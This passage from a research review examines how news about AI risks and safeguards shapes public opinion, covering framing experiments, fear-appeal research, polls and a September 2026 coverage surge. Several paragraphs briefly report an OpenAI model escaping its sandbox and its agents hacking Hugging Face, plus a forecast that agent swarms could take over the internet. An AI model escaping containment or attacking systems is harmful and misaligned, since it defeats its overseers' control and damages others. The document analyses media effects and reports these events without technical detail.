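The bad news had about twice the effect of the good news on beliefs about AI's impact. If such effects added up, a newspaper would need two hopeful articles to offset each worrying one, and mostly positive coverage might not reassure readers. But nobody in the survey read both articles, so this is a guess about how the effects would combine.

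Two problems make the figures less reliable. The researchers dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. The article groups therefore lost some of their least attentive members, so the comparison is no longer strictly between random groups. They ended with 829 and 877 people, against 1,330 in the control group. The published text also gives identical coefficients for support for development and for a separate question on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a misprint.

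A German experiment reported in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle, 2026) found much smaller effects. Each of its 1,151 participants read one of six short mock newspaper articles about robots that work alongside factory staff. The articles covered safety, job security or workers' autonomy, each in a positive and a negative version. Readers rated the tone of the two versions very differently, but their opinion of the robots hardly changed. Perceived benefits averaged 64.8 per cent after a positive article and 62.8 per cent after a negative one, while overall value averaged 60.0 and 56.8 per cent.

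Brauner and his colleagues write that negative articles raised perceived risk, but the average scores they report are lower for negative articles (55.8 per cent) than for positive ones (61.4 per cent). A diagram of their design labels the same scale "perceived safety", so these may be safety scores. The two versions also differed in their facts as well as their emphasis. Readers were told to expect 30 per cent fewer serious injuries in one version and 30 per cent more in the other, yet their opinions shifted by only a few points.

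Among people who had read a negative article, those who saw high risks gave less weight to the benefits when judging the robots' overall value. Among readers of positive articles, the weight given to benefits did not depend on how risky they thought the robots were.

### Subject matter and wording

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, compared the effects of wording and subject matter. They gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either chatbots' underlying models or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. Half read versions that described the systems in human terms, for instance saying that nobody fully understands how models "think", and the other half read versions that described mechanisms. The wording made little or no difference to people's views on most questions.

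A further 97 people read excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and major harms. They became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that safety testing works. Hou and her colleagues calculated that the data were about 147,000 times more likely if views on AI's effect on society had changed than if they had not. For confidence in safety testing, this ratio, called a Bayes factor, was 37. The results were inconclusive for views on whether humans might lose control of AI, although that is one of the dangers the literature on catastrophic risk stresses most.

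The fall in confidence in testing bears most directly on the concern that news coverage leaves out mitigation, because people who had read only about dangers came to expect less of a remedy. This result is less secure than the one about society. The researchers asked the same question about society before and after the reading, but they asked different questions about testing, always in the same order, so part of the change in confidence could come from the questions.

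An article's subject therefore seems to affect readers more than its wording does, which makes news selection more important than some complaints about sensational language suggest. Vividness is a partial exception. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia read a short story about harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than stories that gave statistics, and participants' ratings of vividness accounted for the difference. Sad headlines also attracted more clicks in the Upworthy trials. Stories about successful safeguards have no victim to make them vivid or sad, which puts them at a disadvantage.

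### Fear, efficacy and avoidance

The Extended Parallel Process Model, which the communication scholar Kim Witte published in 1992, breaks a person's response to a frightening message into steps:

1. The person judges the threat, meaning how severe it is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message.
2. If the threat seems serious, they become afraid and consider the recommended response. They ask whether it would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).
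3. If both answers are encouraging, they act to reduce the danger. Witte calls this danger control.
4. If not, they act to reduce the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or resenting the messenger. This is fear control.

An article about criminals who clone a relative's voice can satisfy the second step in one sentence, by advising families to agree on a password. This is harder for an article about human extinction, because readers can write to a legislator but may doubt that the legislator will listen or that a law would help.

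Most tests of the model concern health. In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, Witte and Allen (2000) pooled earlier studies and found that strong fear appeals combined with strong efficacy messages changed behaviour most. Strong fear appeals with weak efficacy messages produced the most defensive reactions, as the model predicts.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people. Overall, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who saw one scored higher than about 61 per cent of those in the comparison group. Frightening messages worked better with an efficacy statement, but the data did not support the claim that messages without one backfire and leave people less willing to act than if they had never seen them.

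Peters, Ruiter and Kok used stricter criteria in *Threatening communication*, accepting only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour rather than intentions. In the six studies that qualified, a strong threat had more effect on behaviour when efficacy was high (a difference of 0.31 standard deviations), but six studies are few for a theory that so many campaigns rely on.

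The most relevant question for AI news is which kind of efficacy information makes fear appeals work better. In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) coded 158 comparisons with 19,736 people according to the efficacy information in each message. Fear appeals worked better when they gave evidence that the recommended action was effective, such as a statement that vaccination is the best protection against tetanus. Telling people that they were able to take the action had no detectable additional effect, and telling them that the action was ineffective did not measurably weaken the message.

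If this carries over to AI, an article helps more by showing that a safeguard works than by encouraging readers to feel capable. An article on a failing safeguard, like those on the slow pace of repairs in Project Glasswing, might discourage people less than one would fear. But the health studies recommended things readers could do themselves, such as getting vaccinated or checking their skin for moles. Readers have no comparable way to protect themselves against a model's misbehaviour, and the responses that would help most are up to companies and governments.

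The health experiments are also badly suited to detecting avoidance, because researchers pay or ask people to read the whole message, while a frightened newspaper reader can stop. A finding that fear appeals do not backfire among people who have read them does not show how many of those people would have stopped reading outside the experiment.

### Fearful and hopeful articles about AI

A master's dissertation at Oxford tested these ideas on existential risk from AI, with 1,200 Americans in four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an article explaining that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping control. The fearful version covered only the risks, the hopeful version stressed promising work to reduce them, and the mixed version began with the risks and then turned to that work. The fourth group was a control.

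The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. In the control group, 2 per cent of people gave existential risk the highest of seven ratings, compared with 9 per cent of those who read the fearful article. The mixed article had the next largest effect and the hopeful one the smallest, though even the hopeful article raised perceived risk above the control group's level. An article about mitigation can evidently make a danger more believable, since it has to explain what the mitigation is meant to prevent.

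All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that hope is more persuasive than fear. People who felt more fear supported regulation more, and so did those who thought regulation would work. The hopeful article did well partly because its readers were more confident in regulation, and partly because they found the article more credible.

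Fear had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development, while hope reduced support. This suggests that news about mitigation does not necessarily increase demand for policy. A reader who learns that engineers are making progress may want a regulator but see less need for an emergency pause.

Readers of the fearful article, like those of the hopeful one, said they were more likely than the control group to look for information and talk about AI risk, although the effects were small. This suggests that the fearful article did not put people off the subject, at least in their stated intentions straight after reading.

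The study has little statistical power for comparing the articles. With about 300 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.23 standard deviations, which is large for two articles on the same subject. Its author also warned that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each emotion, so any other quality of that article could have produced the result.

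Information about scientific agreement might also make readers more confident. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments based on the gateway belief model, in which people change their own beliefs after learning that scientists agree. Messages about consensus raised people's estimates of how much scientists agree. Higher estimates were associated with more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope, which were in turn associated with support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness.

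How the message worked depended on collective scientific efficacy, meaning how well people thought scientists could work together. It worked more through beliefs among people who rated this ability low, and more through hope among those who rated it high. These experiments concerned AI that does social good, so they are evidence about support for beneficial uses and only an indirect guide to how people respond to news of safeguards. The effects were also indirect, through perceived consensus, and such effects can exist even when the message changes the final outcome very little.

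### Messages tested by campaigners

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 test of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they say they aim to mobilise people to demand policies that reduce AI risk.

In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. This method, maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary scale they can rate everything highly. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk ranked last. A message's theme mattered more than the tactic it used, much as subject mattered more than wording in Hou and her colleagues' experiment.

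The method ranks messages against one another but doesn't measure whether any of them changes readers' views. Existential risk could rank last and still raise concern, as it did in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. A high ranking for jobs also wouldn't show that the message would lead anyone to sign a petition. In focus groups, Trippenbach and his colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected them with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

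One proposed reason for the weakness of existential risk, drawn from terror management theory, is that people tend to shut out reminders of death. Evidence from health messages gives this limited support. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of the theory's predictions about when mentioning death should help or hinder a fear appeal, and none held up. Those predictions were narrower than the general claim that people avoid the subject, so their failure doesn't rule it out. A simpler explanation for the ranking, though, is that a lost job is easier to imagine than the end of humanity.

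Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how much they like what they are hearing, moment by moment. The researchers were looking for a persuasive case for safety rules. They did not name a sponsor or give the number of participants in their summary.

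In July, the researchers argued in their script that people should worry about catastrophe because the heads of AI companies did. This persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In August, the researchers replaced the argument with an account of how an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and hacked targets including Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and the future dangers in the script now seemed plausible to them.

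The change cannot be attributed to the incident alone, because the August groups were different people and the script had also changed. It no longer included a weak argument about AI making people stupid, and it now had an argument about dehumanisation and an acknowledgement that the subject sounded like science fiction. The result is still consistent with the experiment on vivid stories, since an event that has happened is easier to believe than a forecast.

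In July, participants in the groups supported six specific measures, including mandatory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives preferred such measures to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that officials would enforce the rules competently, and one woman asked who was "regulating the regulators". A newspaper could address her objection, which was about response efficacy, by reporting whether existing rules have worked.

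### A before-and-after survey at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. The speaker was Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone. He talked for about 13 minutes, then Kestin put counterarguments and other questions to him for 35 minutes before the audience asked theirs.

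About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match 89 who answered both surveys. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if its development went largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band. The average rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 stayed in the same band.

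The respondents had chosen to attend an evening event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they already gave even odds of disaster before it began. The survey had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. The results are weak evidence about the public's views.

Across the whole audience, the shift in estimates shrank as familiarity with the subject grew. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it, though ten people are too few to conclude much.

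### Mitigation as the only difference

None of these experiments varied the presence of mitigation and nothing else. The table sets out what did differ.

| Test | What differed between groups | Role of remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Subject of five headlines | No group read about a safeguard |
| Articles on AI's benefits or risks | Optimistic or pessimistic account | Not varied |
| Brauner and colleagues | Gains or losses for workers | Not varied |
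| Hou and colleagues | Human-like wording, or articles about danger | Not varied separately |
| Fearful, hopeful and mixed articles | Risks, efforts to reduce them, or both | Varied along with the emotional tone |
| Consensus messages | Information about scientific agreement | Concerned beneficial AI |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Theme of the message | All six themes were problems |
| Engagious | Argument for taking catastrophe seriously | Policy measures in both rounds |

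Comparing the fearful and mixed articles comes closest to showing the effect of adding mitigation to an article about danger. Readers of the mixed article perceived less risk than readers of the fearful one, though still more than the control group. Support for regulation was about the same among readers of both articles. But the mixed article was also meant to make readers feel hopeful, so the comparison tests an emotional appeal as well as information.

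A cleaner experiment would give every group the same article about a danger. One group would also get two paragraphs describing a safeguard and the evidence that it works, another would get two paragraphs on a safeguard that had failed, and a third would get two paragraphs of background of the same length. Researchers would then measure perceived risk, belief in the safeguard and support for particular policies. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, they would need nearly 1,600 people in each group, more than the Oxford study had in its four groups combined.

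Even a clear result might be small, because getting readers to believe efficacy information is harder than printing it. The Indian students who read one climate story with such information were no more confident afterwards. In health research, Bigsby and Albarracín cite an earlier meta-analysis of interventions that did raise people's belief in a response and in their own ability to carry it out. These interventions changed intentions and behaviour by 0.98 standard deviations, far more than the typical fear appeal.

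### One article and months of news

People follow the news for years, but these studies questioned them within minutes of a single reading. The experiments did not measure how much of an article's effect lasts until the next article, which determines whether the effect grows or fades.

Suppose a reader sees one alarming set of headlines a week, and each adds 0.25 points to their rating of AI's capacity for catastrophe, as in Hoes and Gilardi's June study. If a fraction *r* of the accumulated effect remains a week later, the total settles at 0.25 ÷ (1 − *r*). That is 0.25 points if nothing remains, 0.5 if half remains, and 2.5 if nine tenths remain. An increase of 2.5 would take someone from the middle of a five-point scale past its top, so effects must shrink as people approach the end of the scale. Even so, the experimental result is compatible with months of news changing people's ratings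 very little or a great deal.

By 2024, American adults in these experiments, including those in the control groups, had been exposed to a year or more of headlines about ChatGPT, so a study measures the effect of one more article. A small effect could mean that such articles don't persuade people, or that earlier ones already have. The Harvard audience gives some support to the second explanation, since people who knew more changed their views less. In the Engagious groups, by contrast, an incident that was new to most participants made a strong impression even in August 2026.

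The experiments mostly gave each person a single account, but in daily life readers also see competing ones. A reassuring report may cancel the effect of an alarming one from a few days earlier, or may seem like an excuse. The measured effects could therefore overstate what the same articles do outside the experiment. They could also understate the effect of steadily leaving something out. If readers hear about dangers every week and almost never about repairs, their beliefs about repairs depend on the whole run of coverage, which a test with one article cannot reproduce.

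## Polls, coverage surges and demand for policy

Repeated polls can pick up the effect of months of news. But they have no control group, so a rise in worry after a burst of coverage may come from the coverage, from the events behind it, or from people's own experience of AI. September 2026 is a useful case because a large burst of AI news began on a known date, and pollsters had asked about AI shortly before it.

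### The surge of September 2026

On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) reported that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, reported that the post had 104 million views by the next day. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan.

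The story grew over the following weekend. On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower AI development. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives his two main reasons as AI's growing ability to build its successors and the July cyberattack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should slow down.

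Television coverage followed on Monday 14 September. *Networks embrace their latest form of panic* (2026), a hostile Fox News column, quotes Savannah Guthrie opening that day's edition of NBC's *Today* with "Doomsday warning!" and saying that leading developers saw humanity itself at risk. Her guest, Josh Tyrangiel of *The Atlantic*, said viewers should be "extremely worried". On 15 September, David Muir opened ABC's *World News Tonight* with President Trump's rejection of the warnings. Muir also told viewers that a former researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

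Trump had answered on the Monday in a series of posts. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", compared it to climate change, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) quotes his claim that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) reported that the same day he phoned into a live interview with Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and assured an audience of technology executives that robots would not take over. A week later he was still dismissing the warnings, and Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026) reported that he had promised to speed up.

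News-values theory can account for much of this. Coxon's post was an event with a clear date, a named person and a conflict, and Hubinger's reply, Amodei's essay and Trump's posts each gave newsrooms a follow-up. The coverage presented remedies mostly as demands, such as the call for a slowdown in NBC's opening line. At least one report gave less attention to a rule a company had adopted. The Associated Press's article about Trump had one sentence on the code of conduct that Microsoft published on 14 September to keep AI under human control.

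### Charges of panic

Critics on the right and the left both said the press had spread panic, but they disagreed about who gained from it. On the right, Trump blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, which he said pleased only China. Basu reports that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, and his podcast co-hosts suggested a coordinated "psyop" linked to the election season and competition from open-source AI. The Fox News column complained that the networks were broadcasting forecasts instead of facts.

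Welborn's *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?* (2026) reposted an editorial from the website Issues & Insights. The editorial argued that the sudden panic over AI "can't be organic" because Stephen Hawking had warned about AI twelve years earlier, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so three years earlier. But a new event can make an old warning newsworthy without anyone coordinating the coverage. In 2026 reporters had the July cyberattack, a resignation, and a senior colleague who agreed with the person resigning. The companies may still have timed some of their statements for publicity.

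In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), the technology writer Karl Bode argued from the left that the industry itself had created the panic. He wrote that doomsday talk helps companies overstate what their software can do and makes it easier to pass laws that protect them. He also thought it distracted the public from pollution, harm to workers and the collapse of regulation. He noted that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and had offered no evidence for his claim.

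The main reply to both charges is that the networks reported what people inside the companies had said. Hubinger and Amodei still worked at Anthropic, and Altman ran its main rival. Bode accuses the press of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness, but the NBC and ABC passages that Fox News quoted contain no such claim and are about danger, which does not require awareness.

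This reply shows only that the warnings were real. A journalist can report accurately that a researcher expects a catastrophe without checking whether the expectation is reasonable. Journalists could check the attack on Hugging Face, which had happened and left a record, but a swarm taking over the internet within a year was a forecast. Bode's complaint is strongest where programmes presented the two together. Most of the public did not share his suspicion of the companies' motives. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) reported that only 26 per cent of respondents in a September Politico poll thought AI leaders' warnings about existential risk were a marketing stunt.

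### Answers before and after 8 September

A poll's publication date does not reliably show whether it was conducted before or after the surge. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) was online by 7 September, the day before Coxon's post. Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, published on 20 October, had AI among the top ten fears for the first time, but Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) noted that researchers had collected the answers in the spring. People who saw the October headline might have attributed the result to broadcasts that aired after the survey was conducted.

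The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania polled largely the same people twice before the surge. Its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) gives the February and March results, and its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares them with those from June and July. Quinnipiac University asked one question both before and after the surge. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports the March answers, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives those published on 30 September. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* followed on 8 October.

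| Poll | When people answered | What pollsters asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February to 20 March | AI's impact on the US over the next ten years | 42% negative, 17% positive |
| HotHardware (Quinnipiac) | March | Will AI do more harm or more good in your daily life? | 55% more harm |
| Marketplace (Chapman) | Spring | How much various things frighten you | AI "harming the political process" third, "hurting the economy" seventh |
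| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June to 19 July | As in February | 39% negative, 18% positive |
| Gallup | 2026, before 8 September | Does AI do more harm, more good, or equal amounts? | 39% more harm, 52% equal |
| Landymore (Politico) | September | How likely advanced AI is to destroy humanity | About two thirds say at least a "moderate" chance |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September | As in March | 53% more harm |
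| Quinnipiac University Poll | September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |

Quinnipiac's question about harm and good is the only one in the table asked both before and after 8 September. About 1,400 people answered in March. If the September sample was similar in size, the two-point fall has a margin of error of about 3.7 points, so the true change probably lay between a fall of 5.7 points and a rise of 1.7. A month of warnings about extinction seems to have done little to change what people expected from AI in their own lives. The question may not capture the surge's effect because it is about personal life, and someone can fear a catastrophe and still find AI useful at work.

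Opinion of AI had become more negative before the September coverage, so the coverage cannot have caused that change. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026. Gallup's figure rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent in 2026, close to the 40 per cent recorded in 2023.

General opinion was stable between Annenberg's two waves, just before the surge. Belief that the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 2.5 points and the expectation of a negative impact fell by 2.4, but neither change was statistically significant. Among the same people, opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49 to 61 per cent, so the survey could detect a change within four months. People may learn about a local data centre from a public meeting or an electricity bill as well as from the news.

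The longest poll series suggests that concern rose in a single step. Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited.

| Date | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| July to August 2023 | 52% |
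| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |
| June 2026 | 52% |

The rise of 14 points came in the months after ChatGPT's release, when AI coverage surged. The figure has hardly moved since, although the OECD's monitor found about 3.5 times as many AI incidents a month in the news in 2025 as in 2022. News may have affected opinion more while AI was unfamiliar, which would fit the experiments in which better-informed people changed their views least. But millions of people also tried ChatGPT in the months after its release, so their own experience could explain the rise equally well. The question also doesn't measure how concerned people are, so someone who goes from mildly to very concerned gives the same answer each time.

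### Differences in wording

These polls asked different questions, which accounts for most of the apparent surge in fear when their results are read in date order. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters surveyed between 29 May and 3 June thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. In September, about two thirds of Politico's respondents saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, and 73 per cent of Quinnipiac's were concerned that it might threaten human survival.

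The same person could contribute to all three figures without changing their views. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 15 per cent would tell Jain that it is unlikely. They might tell Politico that the risk is "moderate", and Quinnipiac that they are very concerned, since most people would worry about a 15 per cent chance of death. Jain's poll measures whether people think extinction is more likely than not, Politico's whether they put the risk above some vague lower level, and Quinnipiac's how concerned they feel. The results do not rule out a rise in September, but they can't be used to estimate its size.

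Comparing polls that asked different questions can also make concern appear to have fallen. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reported that 80 per cent of Quinnipiac's March respondents were concerned about AI. The September figure was 73 per cent, even though that was the most alarming month of the year, but the September question covered only human survival, while the March question covered AI in general.

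Small differences in question wording also affect poll results. Gallup found that 39 per cent of people expected AI to do more harm than good, far below Quinnipiac's 55 per cent, largely because Gallup offered "equal amounts" as an answer and 52 per cent chose it. In an October 2025 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 48.6 per cent of Americans considered AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7 per cent considered it that risky for the average American. The same people answered both questions in the same week, and the 14-point difference is as large as the whole rise in Pew's series.

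Of the poll questions asked before and after the surge, those about the pace of AI are the most alike. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a January Fox News poll in which 59 per cent thought AI was moving too quickly and 6 per cent too slowly. AP-NORC's figures were similar, at 64 and 8 per cent. The five-point difference in the share answering "too quickly" is weak evidence of a rise, because the two pollsters used different samples and wording.

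Better evidence comes from the polling company YouGov, which has repeatedly asked since 2023 whether people worry that AI will end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who worry had grown from 42 to 61 per cent by September 2026, while the share of conservatives had gone from 45 to 44. YouGov (2025) had already found more Americans worried than in March of that year, so part of the increase came well before Coxon's post. The poll therefore shows a real rise in fear of extinction among liberals, but not conservatives, over at least two years.

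Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI are rare and that most surveys are snapshots. Its comparison of five surveys, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), found more negative than positive answers in every one. Americans' overall view therefore doesn't depend on wording, though the percentages do. But comparing different surveys at one time cannot show whether that view changed in September.

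### Gloomier regions, gloomier news

Opinion of AI differs more between regions than it has changed within the United States. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes similar results from a Gallup and Microsoft poll of 37 countries. Negative feelings outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Britain, Canada, New Zealand, Ireland, the Netherlands and Malta also ranked near the top for worry.

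Coverage seems to match North Americans' nervousness about AI. Piper and Pearman found North American newspapers more than twice as likely as those in China, India and the Middle East to write negatively about AI. This correlation is weak evidence that the news made North Americans nervous.

One reason is that Piper and Pearman compared only four regions. If coverage and opinion were unrelated, the region with the gloomiest news would still have the most worried public one time in four. Their news sample also doesn't match the opinion polls, because its articles end in September 2024, two years before the polls, and it includes no newspapers from Latin America or Europe. Egypt and Palestine do not fit the pattern, since AI news in the Middle Eastern outlets was rarely negative, though Egyptians and Palestinians may not read those outlets.

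Editors in a nervous country may also choose worrying stories because their audience already worries. Other factors could make both the press and the public gloomier, such as slow economic growth, distrust of technology companies or, in some countries, the absence of state control over newspapers. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a scientist at Gallup, told Gault that in places with a lot of stress, the general mood might affect how people respond to AI.

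Individuals' survey answers in the United States also complicate the idea that hearing about AI creates worry. In Annenberg's summer survey, 91 per cent of heavy AI users had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, and 29 per cent expected it to have a negative impact on the country. Among non-users, 53 per cent had heard that much and 54 per cent expected a negative impact. People who like AI probably use it more and follow it more closely, so the figures do not show that information reassures people. Gallup found a similar link between use and lower worry in its international survey but could not tell which caused the other.

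A stronger test would follow the same people in several countries for a year or more, record which news they saw, and check whether changes in coverage came before changes in opinion. Re-interviewing people is feasible, since 93 per cent of the spring respondents in Annenberg's panel answered again in the summer.

### Testing whether coverage moves legislators

Researchers who want to know whether news affects lawmaking often start by counting both over time. For each week they record the number of articles on a subject, *N*, and the number of hearings, speeches or bills about it, *A*. They then estimate how far each one predicts the other a week later:

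*A* this week = *a* + *b* × (*A* last week) + *c* × (*N* last week)

*N* this week = *d* + *e* × (*N* last week) + *f* × (*A* last week)

If *c* is clearly above zero, legislators tend to act after coverage, even allowing for what they were already doing. If *f* is clearly above zero, newsrooms tend to follow politicians. Both can be true, and September had examples of each. On 16 September, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported Senator Chris Van Hollen's call for mandatory safeguards and testing, which followed days of alarming news. The previous evening, ABC led with the president's response.

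The equations cannot separate the effect of coverage from the effect of the events that cause it. After the Hugging Face attack, a senator might have acted because of a security briefing, and *c* would be positive even if no legislator had read a newspaper. Researchers can look for weeks when an unrelated event, such as a war or the Olympic Games, pushed AI out of the news. If legislators also did less about AI in those weeks, the coverage itself probably mattered. Researchers could also send a set of news articles to a randomly chosen half of legislators' offices and compare what the two halves do afterwards.

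No published study appears to have used these designs on AI laws. The closest evidence is *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a survey of about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and a similar number in 2023, after it. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent overall, from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats. The share who thought AI's long-term impact would be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent.

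This change was much larger than in most polls of the public and came over the same period as Pew's 14-point rise. Hatz and her colleagues say they could not rule out other influences, and officials could also try ChatGPT themselves. State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, 440 per cent more than the year before, but only 14 became law. Attention may lead politicians to propose laws more readily than to pass them. In both the 2023 survey and the one before it, 52 per cent of officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, which would limit how far they could act on their new concern.

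There is also evidence that politicians influence public opinion. Hatz and colleagues cite research showing that on polarised issues people tend to adopt the position of their own party's leaders and pay less attention to the arguments. YouGov's split between liberals and conservatives looks like an example, as does a poll taken just after Trump's posts. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

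The timing is evidence against attributing the party gap to Trump's posts. In February and March, 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI, also a 24-point gap. The two questions differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but a large party gap existed before the president called the danger a hoax. Testing for his influence would require polls that asked the same question in the weeks before and after 14 September.

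Politicians may also have reasons to avoid the subject regardless of news coverage. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. In the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45 per cent were willing to sign a petition. Other participants read a fictitious political statement that was pessimistic, optimistic or balanced about the effect on jobs. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

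However, the statements did not mobilise people. Reading the optimistic or balanced one cut willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points. Only about 3 per cent of all participants signed one, though 43 per cent had said they would. Battiston and his colleagues think parties hesitate to campaign on AI because raising the issue changes what voters want without making them more likely to act. The balanced statement promised both to promote the technology and to protect workers, so readers may have felt that someone was already dealing with the problem. That explanation would fit the finding that hopeful articles reduced support for a pause, but the experiment cannot confirm it.

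### What people ask for

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68 per cent thought the government had done too little and 8 per cent too much. In its spring survey, 43 per cent of those who expected AI's impact to be very positive still wanted more regulation. Quinnipiac found in September that 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

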